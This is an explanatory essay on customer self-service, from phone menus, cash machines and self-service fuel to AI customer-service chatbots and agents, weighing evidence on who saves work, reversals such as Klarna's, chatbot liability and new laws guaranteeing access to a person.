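Suppose half of a company's calls are simple and take two minutes, and the other half are complicated and take ten. Out of 100 calls, staff spend 100 minutes on simple ones and 500 on complicated ones. If the menu and website take over every simple call, staff handle 50 percent fewer calls but do only 17 percent less work. A manager who expected each automated call to save the average cost of a call, such as the industry's $5.50, would overestimate the savings threefold.

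The insurance customers sorted their requests this way when they ordered ID cards online and phoned about medical treatment. The 29 percent fall in calls about clear information also fits. *Fallback staff*, the people who handle what the automated system can't, then have a harder job, like the cashiers who got the full carts once shoppers with a few items went to self-checkout. Their average call length rises even though no one is working more slowly, so it becomes a poor measure of their performance.

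Companies can still save a good deal if simple calls take up most of the staff's time. If 90 of the 100 calls in the example above were simple, the menu would remove 180 of 280 minutes. A company needs to know how long each kind of call takes, as well as how many there are.

### Satisfied or stuck?

The bank's online customers were more likely to stay, but greater satisfaction may not be the reason. *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?* (Buell, Campbell and Frei, 2009) combined a year of transactions by 26,924 customers of a large US bank with a satisfaction survey and a record of who was still a customer a year later. People who did more of their banking through self-service were neither more nor less satisfied overall.

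Customers stayed longer with their bank only if they used online banking or online bill payment. Heavy users of cash machines and the automated phone line were no more loyal than other customers. The reason seems to be that online bill payment makes leaving more work. Customers who pay bills online have to enter each payee's details, and enter them all again if they switch banks, while one bank's cash machine works much like another's. If this is right, the customer's unpaid setup work helped the bank both by replacing clerks and by making the customer less likely to leave.

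The study inferred these switching costs from the loyalty that remained after accounting for satisfaction and for characteristics such as age and account balances, so they could include some other advantage of online banking. The survey also reached people within a day of a branch visit, so it left out customers who never visit one.

Customers who talked to the bank's phone agents more were clearly less satisfied. The bank's executives thought that people called when something had already gone wrong. If they were right, a company that judged its phone staff by satisfaction scores would be blaming them for problems that started elsewhere.

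The 5 percent of customers who relied most on a self-service channel were more satisfied than other customers, whose satisfaction fell the more they had to use it. Buell and colleagues concluded that companies should offer self-service without forcing anyone to use it.

### When the phone line is missing

Some organizations push customers online. According to HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university, Lufthansa charged American customers more for booking by phone, and Bank of America charged some online customers in Massachusetts a fee in any month when they used a teller. A 2011 Florida law required people to apply for unemployment benefits online.

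Hui and Png (2015), in *Migration of Service to the Internet*, used a natural experiment to study what happens when people can't sign up for a service by phone. In June 2003 the US government opened its Do Not Call registry, a list of people who don't want calls from telemarketers. Anyone could sign up online, but for the first ten days only people in states west of the Mississippi could do so by phone. Registrations were 27 percent lower where people could only sign up online. Most of the missing registrants signed up once they could call, and after two weeks the shortfall was 4.3 percent.

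About 41 percent of people had no internet connection at home, so many of them must have found another way to register or waited for the phone line. HKUST takes this as a reason to be less pessimistic about moving services online. But the 4.3 percent loss came from a ten-day delay. A government that never opened a phone line would probably have lost more people, though perhaps fewer than 27 percent, since some of those who waited could have gone online if they had to. Signing up is also a short, one-time task, while applying for unemployment benefits in Florida involved an online skills test and regular reports on the job search, which gave people many more chances to get stuck.

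### Sludge and callers' time

Researchers call this kind of friction *sludge*, meaning the time and hassle of getting an organization to do what it should, such as correct a bill or explain why it rejected a claim. *Administrative burden* is a broader term, used mostly for government services, that includes learning what a program requires, filling in its forms and putting up with the stress. Either can overlap with customer labor, but customer labor such as scanning groceries helps produce the service, while a third call about the same billing error usually gets the customer nothing beyond what a correct bill would have provided.

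To measure sludge in health insurance, Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford's business school, and colleagues at the polling company Gallup asked about 6,200 people how long they had spent on the phone with their health insurer's administrators in the previous week. The average was 5.5 minutes, according to *The Staggering Costs of Health Insurance "Sludge"* (Andrews, 2021), an article from the business school. That comes to nearly five hours per person over a year. Most people make no such call in a given week, so the average reflects much longer calls by a smaller group.

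At $37 an hour, that time is worth about $21.6 billion a year across the American workforce. The Stanford article describes the whole sum as lost working time, but BenefitsPRO (2020), a trade publication, reports that only 53 percent of the hours, worth $11.4 billion, fell during work. At the $12 an hour assumed earlier for shoppers, the total for all the hours would be about $7 billion.

Pfeffer's larger estimates are weaker. People who had talked to an insurer's administrator in the previous week were 35 percent more likely to have missed at least a day of work. The study's estimate for this missed work is $26 billion a year, plus $95 billion for productivity lost because those people were less satisfied with their jobs. Illness could explain some of the link, since sick people both miss work and call their insurers. The researchers adjusted for self-reported health, but that could easily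 fail to account for a newly diagnosed illness or a sick child.

The survey also didn't separate time in the menu, time on hold and time talking to someone, so it can't show how much of the burden comes from automation. Some calls would be necessary even with the best insurer. Pfeffer blames employers more than insurers, because employers choose the insurer and rarely check how much employee time it takes up. An employer that picks a cheaper plan with worse phone service saves on premiums and isn't billed for the hours its staff spend on hold.

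## When has self-service saved work and lasted?

Self-service gas pumps and cash machines have lasted for decades, and both probably reduced total work. Their users rarely feel that a company has given them its work. Tablets on restaurant tables have a shorter record, but they also seem to have saved customers time.

### Cash machines

Before cash machines, customers had to queue at a branch during banking hours and tell a teller how much they wanted to withdraw. The teller checked the account, counted the notes and recorded the withdrawal. A cash machine does nearly all of the teller's work. Very little of it moves to the customer, who still chooses the amount and now also inserts a card and types a code.

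The machine was also much cheaper for the bank. Each transaction cost 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to figures from the writer David Oks that the investment firm Marcellus reproduces. Easier access leads people to make more withdrawals, but a customer would have to make about four times as many before the bank lost its saving.

Even so, the total number of tellers did not fall for a long time. Bessen (2015) calculated in *Tellers, toil and technology* that the average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply only about 7 percent fewer tellers in cities (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Across the country, the number rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The economics blog Conversable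 Economist (2015) explains that banks could open more branches because each needed fewer staff. States were also lifting limits on branches then, so some of the new ones would probably have opened anyway.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time cash machines saved customers. The largest savings probably came from shorter trips and from not having to leave work before the bank closed, since typing in a withdrawal takes about as long as asking for one. Customers also gained if the bank spent the money it saved on a branch nearer their homes. It is less clear that banking became cheaper for them, and many banks charge people who use a competitor's machine.

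Teller jobs eventually fell sharply. In an essay quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Technological change is not additive; it is ecological*, Oks attributes the drop to the iPhone. He argues that cash machines took over one task in a system that still relied on branches, while mobile banking removed much of the reason to visit a branch.

The timing fits, but access to online banking doesn't explain the fall by itself. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that the share of American households banking online rose from 4 percent in 1995 to over 70 percent in 2016, but that branches persisted. The bank customers who went online in 2006 didn't visit branches less often either. Phones may have mattered more because they let people deposit checks and pay without cash, and depositing checks and withdrawing cash were two of the main reasons to see a teller. Bank mergers and cost cutting after the 2008 financial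 crisis probably also contributed.

### Self-service fuel

The best measurements come from filling stations. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) used census records of individual American stations from 1977 to 1992, when the share offering self-service rose from 38 to 80 percent. The census counted each station's employees but didn't count attendants separately, so they estimated how employment rose with the gallons sold at full-service and at self-service pumps, allowing for other work such as repairs and running a shop.

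By their preferred estimate, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three with self-service. Other versions of the calculation put the reduction anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Their preferred figures, along with their assumption that a typical customer bought 10.5 gallons in four minutes, give a rough count of total work:

| Minutes per fill-up | Full service | Self-service |
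|---|---|---|
| Paid labor | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Driver at the pump | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total work, before any queue | 10.3 | 8.9 |

Paid labor is more than four minutes, presumably because attendants also wait for cars. The average pump was in use for only about two hours a day. Drivers arrive and leave with their cars, so they don't have to wait between customers.

Total work falls if the driver takes less than 1.4 minutes longer than an attendant. That seems likely, since the pump controls how fast the fuel flows. But drivers had to walk inside to pay, whereas an attendant would have taken the money at the car. Card readers at the pump eliminated this walk, but in 1993 Mobil, which had installed the most, had them at fewer than a quarter of its stations. The savings since then have probably been larger for both stations and drivers.

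As with tellers, total jobs did not fall. Employment at places selling gasoline rose from about 721,000 in 1977 to 922,000 in 1997, because stations grew, stayed open longer and replaced repair shops with convenience stores. The share of station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from 46 percent in 1979 to 27 percent in 1992. Basker and colleagues also estimate that leaving out drivers' work inflated the growth in gallons sold per worker by about 12.5 percent between 1977 and 1992.

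### What happened to fuel prices

Self-service gasoline cost about 7 percent less than full-service gasoline in 1982, or 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars, but it saved only about 1.8 cents a gallon in labor. Basker and colleagues think full-service stations were charging extra to customers who would pay it. The economist Kim, who tracked prices at individual stations in South Korea, reports that as self-service spread there between 2010 and 2015, the stations that kept full service added extras and raised their prices. The price gap between full service and self-service therefore overstates what drivers gained from self-service.

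Melo's before-and-after comparison in rural Oregon avoids this problem, and it shows that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon. The 1.8 cents of labor would be a little over 3 cents in 2018 money, so drivers seem to have received most or all of the saving. But the 1.8 cents comes from much older stations, and stations with card readers probably save more labor, so owners may still have kept some of the gain. Even so, Oregon's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms always keep what self-service saves them.

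Oregon Economic Analysis (2012), a blog by the state's economists, calculated that Oregon would have about 2,400 fewer station workers if it employed as many per resident as Washington, where drivers could pump their own gas. That reduction of about a quarter is close to the later estimate from the census records, although the two states' stations differ in other ways. The blog expected self-service to lower prices by only a few cents a gallon.

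### Oregon's change of law in 2023

Oregon ended the rest of its ban on self-service fueling in August 2023, 72 years after adopting it. According to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, drivers in 20 rural counties can now pump their own fuel at any station, at any hour. In the other 16 counties, stations may offer self-service at up to half of their pumps, but only while an attendant is available, and they must charge the same price for self-service and full service.

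In his Cato Institute brief, Melo predicted a larger price cut in urban counties than in rural ones because urban wages were higher. The new rules make this unlikely, since a station that must still employ an attendant saves little labor and can't offer a discount for self-service alone. In East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023), a spokeswoman for AAA, the motorists' association, expected no drop in prices.

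Interviews with Portland attendants suggest that some of their work changed instead of disappearing. *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?* (Trueherz, 2024) describes attendants showing drivers where to insert a card, which buttons to press and how to hold the nozzle. Some drivers had put diesel in gasoline cars, and one sprayed fuel inside her car. These problems should become rarer as people learn, but an attendant who explains the pump to a driver may save no time.

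The effect on employment is harder to judge because stations were already short of staff. Oregon had 596 vacancies for attendants in 2022, up from 200 in 2017, and employers considered 93 percent of them hard to fill. Self-service could therefore cover jobs that nobody had taken, as it did in some supermarkets. But one attendant had moved to a night shift elsewhere after his station cut staff that summer.

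New Jersey still bans self-service gas. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames the ban for keeping Buc-ee's, a chain of very large travel stops, out of the state.

### Tablets on restaurant tables

*At Your Service on the Table* (Tan and Netessine, 2017) studied 66 restaurants of a casual dining chain in one American metropolitan area as the chain put a tablet on every table in 2013 and 2014. Diners could use the tablet to read the menu, reorder alcoholic drinks, play games and pay. The tablet could also have taken food orders and the first round of alcoholic drinks, but the chain left those to waiters so that they could deal with allergies and special requests and check ages.

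*At Your Service on the Table* used 2.6 million bills to compare restaurants that had their tablets with those still waiting for them. With tablets, meals became about 10 percent shorter, a reduction of five or six minutes from an average of 55. The average bill rose by about 1 percent in the published version, compared with nearly 3 percent in the 2017 draft. The sales figure therefore seems sensitive to the method, while the estimate for meal length barely changed.

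Diners who paid with the tablet finished much sooner than those who paid a waiter, but people in a hurry are more likely to choose the tablet. The comparison between restaurants is more reliable because it includes all diners, however they paid. *A Look at How Tabletop Technology Influences Table Turn* (Susskind and Curry, 2019) also found shorter meals through direct observation of diners. Whether diners benefited depends on which part of the meal got shorter. They probably didn't miss waiting for the bill, but some may have felt rushed. Tips as a share of the bill didn't change, but this is weak evidence about satisfaction because Americans tip by habit.

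Paid hours did not fall. Restaurants used about as many waiters per hour as before for the same number of tables. Those that had started with fewer waiters added a few, and those with more cut a few, but both changes were around 2 percent or less. Tan and Netessine learned from head office that managers may have worried that waiters would see the tablets as a threat to their jobs.

The tablets may still have freed some of the waiters' time. eHotelier's *Substantial benefits from tabletop ordering technology* reports that Susskind and Curry had earlier found that waiters spent less time on each table. Curry worked for a company that made the tablets, which is a reason for some caution about this result. The tablets also shortened meals more for the slower half of the chain's waiters (about 14 percent) than for the faster half (6 percent).

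The restaurant's gain came from selling more, and nothing in these studies suggests that menu prices fell. *Tired of waiting on a waiter?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Tan's estimate of $1 million in extra profit a month. Shorter meals help a restaurant most when people are waiting for tables, because otherwise the tables stand empty for longer. The data end in July 2014, so they show that diners saved time in the tablets' first year but not whether the tablets stayed in use.

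### What the successful cases share

Self-service seems most likely to save work and last when customers are present or waiting anyway, know best what the task requires, rarely make serious mistakes, and get a shorter wait or a lower price in return. These conditions come from only a few cases, chosen partly because they succeeded. Comparing these cases with ones where a condition is missing makes the conditions more convincing.

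Pumping their own gas takes drivers little extra time because they have to be at the pump anyway. People who applied online for unemployment benefits in Florida weren't already waiting for anything, so all the time they spent was extra, but the law required them to apply that way. Self-service can still add work when users have to be present, since shoppers at self-checkout can take much longer than a cashier.

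Bank customers know how much cash they want, and diners know when they want another drink or the bill. But self-checkout shoppers have to look up the code for loose produce, which a cashier may know by heart. The restaurant chain followed the same principle when it left questions about allergies to waiters. Whether users have the information they need also helps explain why the health insurer's website reduced calls only where its information was clear.

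Customers' mistakes matter less when the equipment keeps the record. A pump measures the fuel as it flows, and a cash machine checks the account before releasing any money. Self-checkout instead relies on shoppers to register every item, and the resulting losses led some chains to scale it back. Customers can also make things worse for each other. The University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School describes a department store that added staff in an area where shoppers had been serving themselves. Sales rose more than the researchers expected, and the chain extended the change to all its stores.

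Oregon's equal-price rule comes close to testing whether customers need something in return for serving themselves. Without a discount, drivers in Portland had little reason to pump their own gas unless it saved them a wait. An attendant told Trueherz that everyone wanted to do it in very hot weather, when the alternative was sitting in a car with the engine off, and that nobody did in heavy rain. This is one man's impression, but it fits with callers pressing zero to escape a phone menu that offers neither a quicker answer nor a lower bill.

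## Does AI customer service resolve problems or hand them back?

Callers press zero to escape a phone menu that can't do what they need. AI customer service could make that unnecessary. Most of these systems run on a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to understand and write ordinary language. Customers can describe a problem in their own words, and the system can look up their order or account and take action, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking.

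Suppose a parcel hasn't arrived. With a phone menu, the customer picks an option, keys in the order number, hears that the parcel is on its way, and then waits in a queue to report the problem to an employee. With an AI system, the customer can describe the problem in their own words, and the system can find the order, check the carrier's records and issue a refund. Unlike self-checkout, this saves work for both the customer, who doesn't have to work out which menu option fits, and the employee, who doesn't have to look up the order or enter the refund.

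Other tasks stay with the customer. Someone who wants a refund for a broken plate may still have to photograph it, because a company that pays every claim invites fraud. If the software can't help, the customer may have to explain the problem again to a person. A wrong answer may also be harder to contest than one from a phone menu. A company can check a recorded message once, but an AI system writes a new answer each time, and a customer who doesn't know the company's rules may not notice a mistake.

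### AI that helps the staff

Some of the best-known evidence concerns AI that advises employees rather than dealing with customers directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom had access to a system that suggested replies during chats, which they could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30 percent, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

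A field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found uneven effects across five groups of agents. Response times fell by about 12 percent in the first group but rose by about 9 percent in the fifth, whose customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

In both studies an employee decided what to send, so customers always dealt with a person and took on none of the employee's work. These results provide little evidence about what happens when the AI talks to customers directly.

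According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), AI tools cut the time the cosmetics company L'Oréal spends handling a customer service case by 64 percent. To issue a discount code, an adviser once clicked through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a prompt. But the 64 percent is the company's own figure, and its meaning depends on which cases L'Oréal counted and whether it included the time customers spent before an adviser took over.

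### AI that handles the chat itself

The strongest evidence on AI that replaces the employee comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from August 2024 with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. In one group, an AI system answered customers who had standard problems while the worker watched and could take over, and the worker handled all other chats. The control group handled every chat without the AI.

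Chats about standard problems became 16.8 percent shorter with the AI, and customers were about as likely as before to contact Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Chat length includes the customer's time, which most call-center statistics leave out. If standard chats last about as long as the average Taobao chat, nearly eight minutes, each customer saved a little over a minute.

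Results vary widely around the average. The table compares chats started by the AI with similar chats handled entirely by control-group workers.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished the chat alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software found the problem too hard and called the worker | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
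| Worker decided to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected an unhappy customer and called the worker | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

A person had to step in for 65 percent of the chats that the AI began, and those customers spent longer than if a worker had helped them from the start. The time saved in the other 35 percent more than made up for this. Weighting the two groups by their share of chats gives a net time saving of about 10 percent, smaller than the 16.8 percent saving in the randomized comparison.

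Standard problems also made up only 5.8 percent of the chats in the study, so if the AI finished 35 percent of those alone, it handled about 2 percent of all chats without a person. The average length across all chats fell by 3.2 percent, or about 15 seconds. Language models have improved greatly since August 2024, and a similar system today would probably finish more chats by itself, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens when the AI hands a chat to a person than about how often it needs to.

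Wang and colleagues found that chats with unhappy customers went worst. Workers who took them over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. The researchers suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes because the software transferred them only after the customer had become frustrated. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they did so earlier and the damage was smaller.

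This part of the evidence is weaker than the overall result. The researchers matched each AI chat with a human one using 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but they could not match on frustration during the chat. Some of the 0.93-point drop may come from angry customers giving low ratings. The chats that the AI finished alone were probably the easiest, which would exaggerate the time it saved on them.

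The low ratings for chats that the AI finished alone are harder to explain, since those customers came back no more often than others. Wang and colleagues attribute the ratings to the AI's communication style. Alternatively, some customers may have accepted an answer they didn't like or given up, neither of which would count as a repeat contact.

Workers with the AI also did slightly better on the chats they still handled themselves. Those chats were 1.8 percent shorter and rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Automation usually makes the remaining work harder by taking the simple requests, but here workers also had more attention for the difficult ones. The company did not reduce staffing, though, and an employer that used the saved time to cut staff would probably lose this benefit.

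### What companies mean by "resolved"

In the Taobao study, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, mostly after a human had handled them. Some of those customers may only have wanted to check on a refund. Still, a company that counts every chat that ends without complaint as solved would report a far higher success rate than one that first checks for repeat contacts within a week.

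Companies that sell AI service systems often use definitions of resolution closer to containment, which also counts people who give up. Intercom, for example, has charged clients $0.99 for each "resolution" by its AI agent, Fin. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also when the customer leaves without asking for more help. A seller that earns money on each resolution has little reason to adopt a stricter definition.

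A resolution rate also depends on which contacts it includes. If a company sends only simple questions to the AI, the rate will look impressive even if the software can't handle harder ones. Anyone comparing two companies' rates would need to know how each chose the contacts, how long it waited to see whether customers came back, and whether it counted those who came back by another route, such as calling after a chat.

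Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published some of the most widely quoted figures in February 2024. It said that in its first month an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats, that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that satisfaction was level with that of human agents. These results are better than Taobao's on every measure, even when compared only with the chats that Taobao's AI finished alone. Klarna's figures imply that customers' time fell by more than 80 percent, compared with about 65 percent for those chats. Klarna's system could be better, but it may also have received easier questions than Klarna's staff did. Klarna didn't assign chats at random, so its figures can't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

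### Cuts, reversals and cuts that lasted

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI would eliminate some kinds of work, such as customer support. He said AI service already "does not make mistakes", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). By then Klarna had begun correcting its own approach to AI customer service.

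Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible remote work so that customers could always reach a human. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, an article on a Polish telecoms site, describes this as Klarna discovering that complicated cases need experts. Chum's title refers to Klarna laying off 700 employees, but 700 was the company's estimate of the assistant's workload, and outside contractors did much of its customer service.

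Klarna's reversal is better described as adding people to an AI service than as going back to a human one. The company kept its AI assistant, and in late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Its wider job cuts also lasted. According to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), Siemiatkowski said the workforce had shrunk by about 40 percent, partly because of AI and partly because the company stopped hiring and didn't replace people who left. The business kept growing with fewer people. Customers spent $4.5 billion on its card in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026).

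The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more completely, though on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted the jobs were not redundant and let the employees stay.

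The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week makes its cut of 45 jobs look doubtful. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, so each call would have to take about 51 minutes of paid time for the drop in calls to free up that many hours. If a call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, the work of five or six people. Staff also need time between calls, but not enough to close that gap.

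Commonwealth Bank is still expanding its use of AI and cutting jobs. It has an AI agent that connects retail customers to the right support, and in July 2026 it was preparing to extend the agent to other parts of the bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports new redundancies among technology staff, which the union called "savage".

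Salesforce, which makes business software, is the usual example of a staffing cut that was not reversed. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other jobs, such as sales, and had stopped replacing support engineers who left. Salesforce sells these agents, so it benefits from presenting the change as a success, but a reduction of about 4,000 is hard to dismiss as marketing.

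Most companies seem to have made smaller changes. In an October 2025 survey of customer service managers by the research firm Gartner, only about 20 percent said they had reduced staff because of AI. More often, staffing was stable while the number of contacts grew. As in supermarkets that installed self-checkout, a company can save labor without dismissing anyone by leaving vacancies open or serving more customers with the same staff. The well-known reversals are a poor sample because a company that quietly stops hiring rarely makes the news.

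### Who pays for a wrong answer?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount didn't apply to completed travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

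Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him and, in the tribunal's words, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

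The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning rests on ordinary contract and negligence law and would probably persuade many of them. California lawmakers later barred the airline's argument. Since January 2026, a company that develops, modifies or uses AI cannot defend itself there by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A later case in China went the other way. A man sued the company behind a general-purpose AI assistant that had given him wrong information about a university and then said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, in a ruling that Chinese media reported in January 2026. It reasoned that the AI could not make a promise of its own and that the company was not bound by what it said. That assistant was answering a question about an unrelated institution, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the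 airline's own prices on its own website. A retailer whose AI misstates its refund policy looks much more like Air Canada.

Winning a case also takes work. Moffatt had to save a screenshot of the chat, write to the airline, file a claim and wait until about 15 months after booking for a decision. Most people wouldn't do this for a few hundred dollars.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes a mistake in one chat out of 100, that each mistake costs the customer $100, and that one in 20 affected customers contests it and wins. Mistakes then cost an average of $1 per chat. The company pays 5 cents of that and customers pay 95 cents, not counting their time. By the industry estimate, a phone call costs $5.50, more than 100 times the company's share, so liability gives the company little reason to fix the errors. If it refunded every mistake without dispute, it would pay the full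 $1 per chat and might still save money compared with phone calls.

### Laws on reaching a person

Lawmakers in several places now want to guarantee that customers can reach a person. The strictest of the new laws is Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025). It lets companies use AI, but not as the only way to contact them, and customers must be able to ask for a person at any point. Companies also can't cut off a call because the wait is too long. A customer who is unhappy with the employee can ask for a supervisor. If there is doubt about whether a company has complied, the company must prove that it has.

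| Measure | Who it covers | How soon a person must respond | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Basic services such as energy and transport, plus large companies | Under three minutes for 95% of requests | Passed, companies still adapting |
| California, AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Signed September 2026 |
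| California food delivery law | Delivery platforms | Promptly, if automation can't solve the problem | Signed October 2025 |
| US Senate bill S. 2495 | Businesses that use AI or overseas staff for customer service | Immediately on request, by someone in the United States | Referred to committee in July 2025 |

Spain's deadline isn't entirely clear. The law's preamble describes a six-month transition, but *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from the certification company Kiwa, gives companies until December 28, 2026. California's AB 1609 should take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet measure how either law affects waiting times or staffing.

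The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would also require companies to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are using AI. The bill is as much about jobs as about service, because it would penalize employers that move call centers abroad. CBS News (2025) reports that about three million Americans work in call centers. Industry analysts warned in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) that the bill could create more problems than it solved.

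The European Union has moved more slowly. Companies can't make a chatbot their only contact channel, but the law firm blog Inside Privacy noted before the latest proposal that consumers had no general right, covering all sectors, to demand a human. A directive that has applied since June 2026 gives people that right when they buy financial services online. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would add nearly twenty obligations on matters such as manipulative design, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and member governments have yet to take positions on it.

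The Commission expects its proposals to prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of their lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the act but argues that it still leaves too much for users to do. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, said existing EU law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where companies use automation.

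On AB 1609, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that a chatbot saves the company money but wastes customers' time and frustrates them over problems that a person could solve in five minutes. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union whose members include call-center staff, so it has an interest in protecting their jobs. Supporters also cite a survey of 594 consumers in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only about 13 percent of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more, so the law's 15-minute limit is longer than most said they would accept.

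The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to an earlier version of the bill, which had a stricter limit of five minutes. The final law requires only a "good faith effort", which a company can show by using commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It exempts hospitals and credit reporting agencies, and the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

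CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the state chamber of commerce and its allies, warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times and pass the cost on to customers. Strict time limits could also push employees to hurry, or to answer routine questions before urgent ones such as fraud. The coalition wanted companies to be allowed to try the AI first and bring in a person only if it failed. That would save staff time when the AI works, but would also let the company decide when it has failed.

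Suppose a company normally gets 40 calls an hour that need a person, but 120 an hour on Monday mornings, and each call takes ten minutes. It needs about seven employees most of the time and 20 on Monday mornings. With a three-minute limit like Spain's, it would need nearly all 20 ready. Under the final California law, it could book appointments for many Monday callers and spread the work over the rest of the day. Customers would get their answers later but wouldn't have to wait on hold.

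## Do AI agents leave their users with less work?

AI customer service acts for a company, but other AI agents act for whoever gives them a task. Someone who needs current prices from 40 suppliers, for example, can ask an agent to visit the suppliers' websites and fill in a spreadsheet. The agent does most of the work the user would have done by hand.

Users still have to specify the task, including details that may seem too obvious to mention, such as whether prices should include tax. They may have to log in to sites that show prices only to registered customers, and answer questions when the agent gets stuck. Afterwards they have to check the result and fix any mistakes.

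### When does delegating pay?

Delegating saves the user time when

S + V + pR < D

where S is the time spent specifying the task, granting access and answering questions, V is the time spent checking, p is the chance that the result needs repair, R is the time a repair takes and D is the time the user would need to do the task alone.

Suppose looking up the 40 prices by hand takes an hour, one spreadsheet in five needs repair, and each repair takes 30 minutes. Repairs then take an average of six minutes per spreadsheet. If the agent puts a screenshot next to each price, the user can check each one in 15 seconds. Checking takes much longer if the agent returns only the prices, because the user has to open every site.

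| Minutes of the user's time | Prices only | Prices with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the task | 5 | 5 |
| Check the result | 55 | 10 |
| Expected repair | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 21 |
| Doing it by hand | 60 | 60 |

The agent makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but the user saves 39 minutes in one and loses six in the other. A more accurate agent wouldn't help much. In the case where the user loses six minutes, even an agent that never made a mistake would only break even, unless the user trusted it enough to stop checking.

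Whether to stop checking is a separate calculation. If an unnoticed mistake costs H minutes later on, and checking catches every mistake, checking is worthwhile when

V < p(H − R)

Suppose H is two hours. With screenshots, the right-hand side is 18 minutes, so the ten-minute check is worth doing. If the agent improves and only one spreadsheet in ten needs repair, the right-hand side falls to nine minutes and the check is no longer worth doing. The user also has less reason to check if someone else bears some of the loss. At the original error rate, a user who bore only half of the two hours would skip the check too.

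### Who reads the extra code?

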